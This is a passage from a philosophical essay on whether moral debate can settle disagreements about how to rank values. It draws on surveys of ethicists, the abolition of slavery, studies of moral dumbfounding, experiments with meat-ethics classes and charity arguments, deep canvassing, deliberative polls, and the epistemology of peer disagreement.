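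The second survey asked about both law and morality wherever that made sense. Instead of relying on blog readers, who choose themselves, Boespflug picked 10 American universities with doctoral programmes and 18 American colleges at random, and invited their 136 ethicists. The results were similar, but only 48 people answered. Even if those 48 were a random sample, the margin of error on an evenly divided question would be about 14 percentage points either way. They also may not be typical of the other 88, since people with unpopular views may be less willing to report them.

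Ethicists may also agree because they share a political outlook. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in both surveys. Boespflug replies that people prone to groupthink would presumably agree about normative theory too, and that agreement among people who start from different theories should count for more. He also argues that being conservative does not reliably predict an ethicist's views.

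His own survey results are evidence against this last reply on the most contested questions. In the first survey, only 11% of conservatives wanted first-trimester abortion to be legal, and only 21% thought assisted dying permissible. In the second, the figures were 75% and 67%, but every percentage he reports for conservatives in that survey could come from a sample of three or four people. Politics therefore seems to predict views on abortion and assisted dying quite well. But people may become liberals partly because of their views on abortion, so this doesn't show that politics causes the moral views.

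Philosophers' verdicts also depend on things other than arguments, such as the order in which questions are asked. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked about both trolley cases, diverting the trolley and pushing the man off the bridge. Of those who took a side on diverting the trolley, 89% would divert it when the questions came in one order and 78% when they came in the other. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions and found that order effects this strong were rare.

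### A commission that agreed on cases

The members of a US National Commission reportedly also agreed on cases while disagreeing on principles. Congress set up the commission in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects, after the press exposed a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which doctors had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Its eleven members included doctors, lawyers and theologians. By 1978 they had made recommendations about research on fetuses, children and prisoners, among other topics.

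Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, later reported that its members usually came close to agreement as long as they took one difficult case at a time and compared it with clearer ones. But they justified their shared verdicts by different principles. Toulmin concluded that their confidence in the verdicts could not have come from those principles.

This is one insider's account, and Toulmin used it to argue for reasoning from cases. The members also had a duty to produce recommendations, which gave them a reason to compromise, but the law professor David Louisell still dissented from part of the report on fetal research. The commission's best-known document, the Belmont Report, lists three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) but does not rank them.

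A defender of the fifth premise can accept all this, because people with opposite rankings can share a verdict, as in Hal's case. Agreement about cases therefore does not prove that anyone has settled a ranking. But such agreement does weaken the practical conclusion that moral argument is unproductive, since the commission's rules protected people whichever principles its members held. Shared verdicts also give people more to test their rankings against when they use reflective equilibrium.

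### How the dispute about slavery ended

Slavery is the best-known example of a settled moral dispute. Aristotle defended it in the *Politics*, though he mentions contemporaries who thought it rested only on force. All 48 ethicists in Boespflug's second survey thought chattel slavery was wrong. People still hold others in forced labour, but they hide it and do not defend it in public. This example counts against the fifth premise only if argument helped end the dispute, and historians have also stressed economic interests and violence.

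Some of the best evidence that argument can settle moral disputes comes from the Quakers of Pennsylvania. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown wrote a protest asking fellow Christians, who feared being captured at sea and sold as slaves in Turkey, how they could do the same to Africans. This is close to Hare's test of whether slaveholders would accept their own principle in the slave's position. Campaigners such as John Woolman spent years visiting slaveholding Quakers to persuade them, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. But nobody had conquered these slaveholders, and those who freed their slaves gave up valuable property.

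Interests clearly affected who found such arguments convincing. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, remarks that it would be surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it unobjectionable. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined in economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the British slave trade was still thriving when parliament banned it in 1807. If Drescher is right, self-interest is a better explanation for the resistance to abolition than for abolition itself.

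The British case also shows how a legal dispute can end without settling a ranking of values. When parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the enslaved people nothing. Members who put property first could vote for this without agreeing that liberty matters more, just as people who put property first could let Hal take the insulin if he paid for it.

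Elsewhere, force was decisive. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and founded the state of Haiti in 1804. In the United States, slavery ended with a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and most southern slaveholders had not changed their minds before they lost it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said in an 1852 speech, "It is not light that is needed, but fire." He argued that there was little left to debate, because southern states punished slaves for crimes and so already treated them in law as responsible human beings.

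Force explains why slavery stopped, but it explains less well why nearly everyone now thinks slavery was wrong. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it by force in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Violence changed the law both ways, but only the shift in moral opinion against slavery has lasted. A sceptic can answer that the winners also controlled the schools, and that people would think differently if slaveholders had won more wars. That could be true, but slaveholding societies controlled education for centuries without getting their victims, or all their own members, to accept slavery.

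The two sides often disagreed about the facts, which affects how I read this history. Aristotle thought some people lacked the capacity to deliberate, and American slaveholders made similar claims about Africans. The second premise already allows that debate can refute such claims. People now agree that nobody may own another person, but that agreement is fairly narrow. It rules out some rankings, or at least some ways of applying them, but leaves Ruth and Daniel free to rank autonomy and life as they do. Slavery therefore shows that a deep moral dispute can be settled, and that argument can help settle it, but it is not a clear case of argument settling a ranking by itself.

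### Why other disputes stay open

How much we can learn from a dispute still being open depends on how quickly debate would have settled it if it could. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that debate can settle a question. Assume that the question would certainly still be open if debate could not settle it, and that it would have an 80% chance of still being open if debate could. Learning that it is open should then raise her confidence that debate cannot settle it from 50% to about 56% (1 ÷ 1.8). If the 80% chance were only 20%, her confidence should rise to about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2).

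Parfit's point that secular moral reasoning is young is a reason to choose the higher figure. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that until recently very few atheists had made ethics their life's work. The exceptions were perhaps Buddha, Confucius and a few ancient Greeks and Romans, and later a few others such as Hume and Sidgwick. Many of Sidgwick's successors studied what moral language means rather than what people ought to do, so by Parfit's count, large numbers of people began studying non-religious ethics systematically only around 1960. He thought it was too early to predict whether ethics would reach agreement as mathematics does.

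However, secular philosophers could build on many arguments that religious philosophers had produced. Parfit's point applies best to recently noticed problems, such as his own puzzles about population size. It is less convincing for older disputes, such as whether pleasure is the only good, which Greek philosophers were already debating without much interference.

Self-interest may also delay agreement. Enoch's example is Peter Singer and Peter Unger's view that people in rich countries ought to give away most of what they own to relieve famine. Accepting it would force most of us either to become much poorer or to think very badly of ourselves, so it would not be surprising if most people rejected it even if it were true. Few people have so much at stake in a mathematical conjecture. Disagreement also lasts longer in science when people have a stake in the answer, as some creationists do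 in biology.

The explanation fits famine relief and slavery well, but it is weaker for the disputes that look hardest to resolve in the surveys. A philosopher gains little money or comfort by being a deontologist. She may have built a career on that view and be reluctant to admit she was wrong, but that is equally true of many scientists. Ruth and Daniel also have no obvious opposing interests, since either could one day be the patient.

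Enoch also mentions that moral questions are complicated and that people reason badly or fail to imagine the lives of others. These causes of disagreement are plausible in Daniel's case if he has never sat with a dying relative. Another proposal is that some disputes have no determinate answer, but Enoch doubts that this helps much. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, people who think it definitely permissible and people who think it definitely wrong are both mistaken, which leaves more mistakes to explain.

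The record also looks worse than it is because settled questions drop out of it. People practised foot-binding for centuries, but over 97% of the ethicists in Boespflug's second survey condemned it, and philosophers do not write papers about whether it is wrong. A question is usually on today's list partly because people still disagree about it, so Chalmers counts the questions that were big at the start of a period. Anyone who tests the fifth premise by listing current controversies has selected the disputes that debate has not settled. But selection cannot explain why the dispute between consequentialists and their critics has gone unsettled for so long.

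Leiter, following Nietzsche, offers a simpler explanation. Philosophers have different psychological needs, each finds arguments for the theory that satisfies them, and there are no moral facts that could prove any of these theories wrong. This accounts for the survey results, including how seldom people change their minds, and it predicts that the disagreement will continue. It explains the agreement about cases less well. Leiter can answer that he is only explaining disagreement about foundations, and that shared upbringing or evolution could explain why people agree about cases.

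Enoch does not think disagreement can decide between this explanation and the realist ones, because how good each looks depends on whether one already had reasons to believe in moral facts. I think he is right about moral facts, but premise 5 is about whether debate can settle a ranking of values. The long dispute about foundations is relevant to that question, because it makes it less likely that philosophers have overlooked a short, decisive argument.

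### Disputes that become radical

Some disputes also resist settlement because of what surrounds them. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, use "radical" more broadly than metaethicists do. They describe seven typical features, though a dispute need not have them all:

- **Collision:** people need a common policy, and no policy can satisfy both sides.
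- **Intransigence:** the disagreement continues even under good conditions for resolving it, and after a decision or a new law.
- **Intensity:** people feel threatened by the opposing view, or even by a compromise.
- **Polarisation:** opinions move towards two opposed camps.
- **Censure:** one or both sides treat the other's view as too harmful to express.
- **Social disruption:** the conflict spreads through a community and can become violent.
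- **Contested epistemologies:** the sides distrust each other's evidence and experts.

Only intransigence under good conditions comes close to what metaethicists call radical disagreement. The other features would probably make argument fail even if one side had an excellent case, for example because people who think the other side's experts are liars will learn little from them.

Lyreskog and colleagues argue that a dispute becomes radical because of its context, not its topic. They suggest that even the dispute over which end of an egg to break, which leads to war in *Gulliver's Travels*, could become radical if it came to stand for tradition or group identity. Abortion may be a radical dispute in one society and not in another. If so, the conflict of values cannot be the whole explanation, because it is presumably much the same in both. They add that a dispute may fade over a generation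 or more, although the underlying question may have changed by then.

Their paper is a conceptual analysis with examples, so it does not show how many disputes have these features or how many would survive better conditions. The September vote on assisted dying had at least the first feature, since parliament had to choose one law for everyone. It seems to have had less of some others, because members changed sides and gave reasons their opponents could understand, which would be surprising if the two camps could no longer communicate.

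### Whether the argument undermines itself

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about free will, knowledge and the mind, as well as about ethics. If long disagreement shows that debate cannot settle which ranking of values is right, it seems to show that debate cannot settle most other philosophical questions either. Shafer-Landau has used this point against people who infer from moral disagreement that there are no moral facts, since few of them want to deny that there are philosophical facts.

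Leiter accepts the consequence. He thinks great philosophers chose their metaphysics and their theories of knowledge to suit their moral commitments, so those subjects are in no better position than ethics. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, answers that this leaves Leiter unable to defend his own argument. Leiter needs the premise that when experts disagree for a very long time, the best explanation is that there are no facts for them to discover. That premise is a claim about metaphysics or knowledge, so if there are no facts in those subjects, there is no fact about whether it is true.

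Leiter might reply that he is relying on ordinary scientific reasoning about what best explains people's behaviour. That would help with the psychological half of his account, since psychologists can study why people adopt theories. It would help less with the other half, because philosophers disagree about questions such as whether the absence of moral facts explains anything.

Sampson raises a similar objection against Justin Horn, who argues that if fully informed and careful people would still disagree, reflective equilibrium must be unreliable for many of them. Horn concludes that nobody should then trust its results without a special reason to think it reliable in her own case. But philosophers also use reflective equilibrium to study knowledge, and they have disagreed for decades about what justifies a belief. Horn's principle about when to trust a method is itself a claim about what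 justifies a belief, so if his argument works against moral beliefs, it also works against one of its own premises. Sampson finds the same problem in arguments from conciliationism, the view that disagreement with an epistemic peer should lower your confidence, because philosophers disagree about that view too.

The third premise of the argument that moral debate is unproductive is that debate cannot show one ranking of values to be better than another. This is a philosophical claim, and people have disputed claims like it since Sextus. Anyone who takes long disagreement as proof that a question cannot be settled must accept that this question cannot be settled either, and so has no way to show opponents that the premise is right.

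Sampson points out that moral disagreement is easier to blame on self-interest or a lack of sympathy because people care so much about the outcome. Few people have a selfish reason to prefer one theory of justified belief to another. By that standard, disagreement about knowledge is more worrying than moral disagreement, even though caring about the outcome might make moral disagreement seem worse.

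An argument that undermines itself may still have a true conclusion. Sampson claims only that nobody can rationally accept the conclusion on the basis of the argument. Sextus went further and welcomed the result, comparing sceptical arguments to purgative drugs, which flush themselves out of the body along with everything else. His position is consistent, but anyone who takes it is left with no opinion about whether moral debate is productive, and so no objection to continuing it.

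A weaker version of the fifth premise avoids the problem. It says that long disagreement is some evidence that a question cannot be settled. Its defender can apply this to her own premise and become only slightly less confident in it. How much less depends, as before, on how quickly debate would have worked. If the right figure is closer to 56% than to 83%, the record gives her reason to expect slow progress but little reason to stop arguing with Daniel.

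## Experiments on whether moral argument changes minds

If Ruth keeps arguing with Daniel, he could change his verdict about the dying woman, move autonomy up his ranking, or change his conduct, such as how he votes on the next bill. He could also keep his opinions but see more clearly what he and Ruth disagree about. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, people often accept a verdict without acting on it.

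Most experiments on moral argument have measured verdicts or behavior. Very few have measured rankings of values, which the third premise is about. Even if an argument changed someone's ranking, that would not show that the new ranking is right, because bad arguments can also persuade people.

### Verdicts without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence is a study he wrote up with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in 2000 but never published in a journal. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes several tasks they gave to about thirty students at the University of Virginia. One was a dilemma about stealing to save a life, where they expected students to weigh up reasons. They expected other tasks, such as an offer of juice that had touched a sterilised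 cockroach, to provoke a strong reaction that students could not explain.

The most famous task was a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged the students who disapproved, pointing out that nobody had come to harm. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that the share who thought the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Haidt wrote that many people said in the end something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

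Royzman and colleagues suspected that the interview had discouraged the students from giving reasons they did have. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer scored 25, and the claim that nobody would face bad consequences scored 20.

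They then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the interviewer's counterargument, and none of them changed their verdict. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, yet all 21 expected bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out this inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or thought they had to answer as if no harm could occur.

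In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no such reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the siblings' behaviour was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still condemned the siblings. When interviewers questioned these four, two women resolved the conflict, as reflective equilibrium recommends, but in opposite ways. One changed her verdict, and the other gave up the principle about harm. A third student said he had only been describing what society thinks, and the fourth kept his inconsistent answers.

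McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply in *Reasons or rationalizations* that people may endorse a reason that had nothing to do with their verdict. Someone who turns down a swim because it is too much effort may also agree that the beach will be crowded. In their online study of 110 people, 20 said the siblings' behaviour was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. By Royzman's criteria, only 14 of the 110 lacked a reason to disapprove, and none was dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues then excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words. That left 52 people, of whom eight (15%) were dumbfounded.

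McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa too. They suggest that it arises when people learn to treat an act as wrong without discussing why. As an example of how little people discuss taboos, they mention a Scottish parliamentary committee that in 2016 took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. If they are right, people should be less prone to dumbfounding about widely discussed subjects such as assisted dying.

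Even on the higher estimates, most people have reasons for their verdicts. The interviews were also a poor test of whether argument works. The main counterargument relied on a premise that most students did not believe, so they could reasonably reject its conclusion.

A more recent experiment suggests that reasoning can shape moral judgments. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences. The change in their verdicts came from their own reflection rather than from an opponent's argument.

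### Attitudes that people regard as moral

Other psychologists have studied whether people hold more firmly to opinions they regard as moral. Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka reported in 2012 that people who opposed torture were less likely to give way to a majority that supported it if their opposition was a strong moral conviction. But these people were resisting social pressure, which is often sensible. In 2016, Andrew Luttrell and colleagues found that just telling people their opinion was based on morality made it more resistant to persuasion.

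People may also refuse to discuss the trade-offs that a ranking of values has to settle. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a psychology review, notes that people who see an issue in moral terms tend to treat trade-offs about it as taboo. Someone who thinks it indecent to compare the value of life with anything else will be hard to draw into an argument about how much weight each value should get.

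Luttrell, Aviva Philipp-Muller and Richard Petty added a qualification in 2019. They found that the more people based an attitude on moral concerns, the better a moral argument against it worked compared with a practical one. This fits the lesson of Hal's case, that an objection has to appeal to something the listener cares about. Daniel may be unmoved by the cost of end-of-life care but still listen to an argument about cruelty.

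### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Some of the best evidence that moral teaching changes conduct comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), which studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat, and the others covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film advocating vegetarianism.

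Among the researchers, Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity groups. On the full seven-point scale, the average difference was 0.35 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider fairly small.

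Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude most small snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The change seemed to last at least several weeks. It came from many students eating somewhat less meat, and only one appeared to have become a vegetarian.

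The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, and all the teachers of the meat groups were vegetarians. They also found no effect on a second measure. When students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, only 10% of those who used them in each group chose a meal without meat, though just a third of students used the vouchers. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, though his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part.

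*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a second experiment, in which the same team tested some of these explanations. This time all 730 students studied meat ethics, about half saw the film, and most of the teachers were not vegetarians. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, or 0.43 standard deviations, and the film made no detectable difference. For purchases, the comparison group was students who were not taking the classes.

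| Group | Meat purchases before | Meat purchases after |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| First experiment, charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second experiment, with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second experiment, without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second experiment, comparison group | 52% | 53% |

The table covers purchases of at least $4.99. The small fall among students who did not see the film could easily be due to chance. If we count all purchases, their share containing meat fell from 30% to 25%, which was barely statistically significant. The team had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the classes, so these estimates are imprecise. But meat purchases fell about as much among students with non-vegetarian teachers as among those with vegetarian ones, which counts against the view that the teachers' example fully explains the fall.

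Students may still have influenced one another. At the end of each class, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did so, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teacher reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

These experiments measured students' opinions and conduct, so they do not show whether students came to rank animal suffering higher. Some may just have learned how farms treat animals and applied values they already had. Opinions also predicted purchases only weakly, with a correlation of −0.13 in the first experiment, so some students may have eaten less meat without changing their opinion.

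It is unclear how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it. They describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then gradually returned to its earlier level by the end of the academic year. But an analysis covering three years put the reduction at 5.6 percentage points and found no sign of reversal.

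Brief messages to the general public have a weaker record. In Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, a 20-minute film did not reduce people's consumption of animal products 12 days later. In *Long-run effects of behavioral interventions*, Eßer, Flörchinger and colleagues sent people newsletters in a 14-month experiment and found no average reduction in self-reported meat consumption. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare*, a review of many studies, reports more positive results, but most of the studies were short and relied on what people said they ate.

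A later review calls meaningfully reducing meat consumption "an unsolved problem". In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, Jan (2025) objects that the review handled missing data badly and relied on guesswork to calculate effect sizes. These studies tested films, leaflets and newsletters more than they tested hour-long philosophical discussions.

### How ethics professors behave

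If studying moral arguments improves conduct, ethicists should behave better than other professors. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight issues, including voting, charity and answering students' emails, and checked some answers against records and their own tests.

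Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% and 45% in the other two groups. However, more ethicists said they never ate it (27%, against 20% and 13%), so these moral views may have had some effect on behavior.

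Across seven kinds of behaviour, ethicists scored 4.4 out of 7, other philosophers 4.3 and the other professors 4.5. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a repeat of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. The results were similar, except that the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

Schwitzgebel and Rust's comparison is weaker evidence about argument than an experiment would be, because it compared people who had chosen different careers, and ethicists might have behaved worse if they had chosen another subject. The results are also compatible with the students' response to the meat classes. A professor who already knows Rachels's argument well is unlikely to change her diet after hearing it again, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that ethicists may follow the habits of the people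 around them or may already have made their changes as undergraduates.

### Arguments for giving to charity

Schwitzgebel (2013), in an earlier review also titled *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, discusses two studies of donations to student charities and two of honesty in the laboratory. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on behaviour, though he thought there was too little research to be sure.

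The charity groups in the first meat experiment give a further reason for doubt. Those students read an article in which Singer argues that people should give money to save lives instead of spending it on luxuries. Afterwards, their stated intention to avoid expensive luxuries was 0.25 standard deviations weaker than that of students in the meat groups. They may have resented the argument, or realised how demanding it was.

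In 2022 Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May published four experiments comparing arguments with stories. Some participants read a philosophical argument for giving, some a story about a child whose life had been improved by donations, and some both, while a control group read an unrelated or neutral text. In three of the experiments, participants had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the story gave about $1 more on average than those who read only the argument, who gave about as much as the control group.

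Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest to find an argument that worked. Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer submitted the winner. People who read it promised about $4 of a possible $10, compared with about $2.60 in the control group. Their argument concerns trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, and goes roughly like this:

1. A donation of $25 can prevent someone from going blind.
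2. Most people would pay $25,000 or more, if they could, to prevent their own child from going blind.
3. The suffering of a child in a poor country matters more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child.
4. So it is good to donate.

This is an argument about weights. A reader can care far more about her own children than about strangers and still accept it, unless she gives family lexical priority. It requires only that the ratio be no more than 1,000 to 1. But the text also describes a child slowly losing her sight, so part of its effect may come from the same source as the story's. The contest measured a single decision made just after reading, not whether people gave more the following year.

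### Deep canvassing

Stories are also central to deep canvassing, a method that campaigners developed to reduce prejudice. Canvassers talk to voters at their doors, ask about their experiences without judging the answers, and tell stories of their own. In 2015, *Science* retracted an early, widely reported study of the method by Michael LaCour and Donald Green after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found serious irregularities in its data.

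Broockman and Kalla ran a field experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked with some of the voters about transgender people and with the rest about recycling. They asked voters in the first group to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. These conversations lasted about ten minutes and reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

In 2020 they reported three more experiments, with 6,869 voters. In one, some canvassers used only arguments about immigration, while others also exchanged stories with the voters. Arguments alone had no effect on attitudes. Conversations with stories moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. This effect is small, less than a quarter of the change in opinion after the first meat class, though unlike the students in that class, the voters had not enrolled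 in a philosophy course.

In a 2025 experiment, Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat held video conversations about immigration and independently varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether she listened especially well. The stories changed attitudes, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Careful listening made people like the canvasser more but did not make her more persuasive.

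A story can supply evidence, as Ashley Dalton's speech to parliament did, so stories do not necessarily bypass reason. Someone who has cared for a dying relative may be able to tell Daniel something about suffering that a list of premises leaves out. Deep canvassing studies do not show whether voters treated the stories as evidence, because the experiments measured attitudes to groups and policies, not people's reasons.

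### An experiment that changed rankings

In the late 1960s, Milton Rokeach asked students at Michigan State University to rank 18 goals, including freedom and equality. He then told some of them that earlier students had on average ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that those earlier students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited the current students to compare their own rankings. More than a year later, the students who had heard this still ranked equality higher than they had at first, and they were more likely than a control group to have responded to an invitation to join a civil rights organisation.

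So a short challenge can change how a person ranks values for a long time, and can affect conduct too. But Rokeach's remark was not a good argument, because someone can rank freedom above equality out of a wish for everyone to be free. The students may have changed their lists because they disliked looking selfish. The lists also concerned what guided the students' own lives, rather than which ranking is right.

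### Agreeing on what the choice is about

People can also gain from a discussion without agreeing on an answer. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire and reads balanced briefing materials. They discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from such polls to study a problem with majority voting. Suppose three voters, Ines, Jack and Kofi, have to choose between a ban on assisted dying, a narrow law for people close to death, and a broad law for anyone whose suffering is unbearable.

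| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Ban | Narrow law | Broad law |
| Jack | Narrow law | Broad law | Ban |
| Kofi | Broad law | Ban | Narrow law |

Kofi puts the narrow law last because he thinks it is unfair to people who may suffer for decades. Ines and Kofi prefer the ban to the narrow law, Ines and Jack prefer the narrow law to the broad one, and Jack and Kofi prefer the broad law to the ban. So each option loses to another by two votes to one. If they vote on two options at a time, the winner depends on which pair they start with.

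Suppose that after a discussion Kofi still wants the broad law but now sees the narrow law as a step towards it, so he prefers the narrow law to the ban. The narrow law then beats the ban with the votes of Jack and Kofi, and beats the broad law with the votes of Ines and Jack. This removes the cycle, although all three still have different first choices.

The voters' preferences are now single-peaked. This means the options can be ordered, here from most to least restrictive, so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. With three options, this requires only that the middle one is nobody's last choice. In the table, every option is somebody's last choice, so no order works. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have strict single-peaked preferences, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

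List and his colleagues measured how close a group comes to this by finding the largest share of its members whose preferences fit a single line. In the example, the share rises from two thirds to the whole group. They reported in 2013 that it generally rose in real deliberative polls too. It rose more on issues people had thought less about beforehand, and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Agreement about the best option did not generally increase.

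This is evidence that discussion can clarify a disagreement. But the polls measured how people ordered policies, and two people who place policies along the same line may rank the underlying values differently. The shared line may also come partly from the briefing materials, which have to describe the options in some order. Kofi's original complaint was about fairness between patients, which a line from restrictive to permissive doesn't represent. If the others answered his complaint, he had a good reason to change his mind. If he dropped it because everyone else was discussing how permissive the law should be, the group avoided a cycle by ignoring his argument.

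## How to judge and act when the right ranking is uncertain

Ruth and Daniel, like the people in deliberative polls, might understand their disagreement better after years of argument and still put different values first. Ruth then has to decide how confident she should be, given that someone as thoughtful as Daniel disagrees with her. The doctor's position is harder, because she has to answer her patient even if no one settles the dispute.

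### Whether disagreement should lower confidence

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick worried about finding his judgment in conflict with another person's when he had "no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in my own". Sarah McGrath built an argument on this remark in 2008. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets it out roughly as follows:

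1. Many of our moral beliefs answer questions that people hotly dispute, such as whether abortion is wrong.
2. On these questions, we have no more reason to suspect error in the people who disagree with us than in ourselves.
3. A belief in that position is not knowledge.
4. So these moral beliefs are not knowledge.

The second premise needs the most support. People also dispute evolution, but we can find out what experts on evolution think. McGrath argues that we can't identify experts in ethics, because there is no independent and uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right, and philosophers who study those questions have not reached agreement. Sherman finds this premise more worrying than the conclusion. A belief can fall short of knowledge and still be good enough to act on, but not if the people who reject it are just as likely to be right.

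McGrath's argument draws on conciliationism. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, motivates this view with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $49. In the past they have been right equally often when they disagreed, so each should now be less sure of her answer. Neither can use her own answer to show that her friend made the mistake, because she has to judge her friend's reliability without relying on the disputed answers or the reasoning that led to them. Similarly, Ruth can't dismiss Daniel on the grounds that he puts life first. If her credence that autonomy comes first is 0.7 and his is 0.1, giving both opinions equal weight would leave her at 0.4.

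But Daniel is only one peer, and Vavova points out that the proportions matter. If Ruth has a hundred peers who split fifty-fifty, she should move towards suspending judgment. If seventy agree with her, she may reasonably stay more confident. How much more depends on how reliable they are and whether they formed their opinions independently. If all hundred did, and each had a 51% chance of being right, a 70–30 split would make the majority view about 83% likely, starting from even odds. If each had a 55% chance, the odds in favour of the majority view would be about 3,000 to 1. Nobody should be that confident about a moral question because of a poll. People pick up moral views from their parents, teachers and friends, so seventy opinions may provide far less evidence than seventy independent judgments.

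Ruth also has to decide who her peers are. Most ethicists who take a side on assisted dying share her verdict, but Sherman reports that Americans were almost evenly divided in a 2014 Gallup poll. If nobody can identify moral experts, it is hard to justify counting only the ethicists. Sherman is tentatively inclined to think that human cloning is not wrong in itself, but he argues that if he counted everyone, he would have to become highly confident that it is wrong, because a large majority disagrees with him. If he counted everyone in the world, he might have to doubt that women should be treated as men's equals.

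McGrath allows some exceptions. She accepts Nathan King's point that abolitionists had good reason to think that money had distorted their opponents' moral judgment. Sherman thinks that supporters of same-sex marriage can say something similar today, because many opponents hold their view out of dogmatism, attachment to the status quo, or other biases. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, replies that many supporters of equality are dogmatic too, and that egoists could equally claim credit for rejecting the status quo. Ruth can't easily use such an exception against Daniel, because he has nothing obvious to gain from his view.

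Vavova limits the effect of disagreement in a different way. She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees about many others, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about all of them. To judge how reliable each person is, you have to set aside whatever you disagree about. You and Ann still have enough common ground to give you good reason to consider her a peer, but you and Clarisse have none left, so you have no such reason to consider her one. Vavova concludes that conciliationism doesn't require people to give up their most basic moral beliefs.

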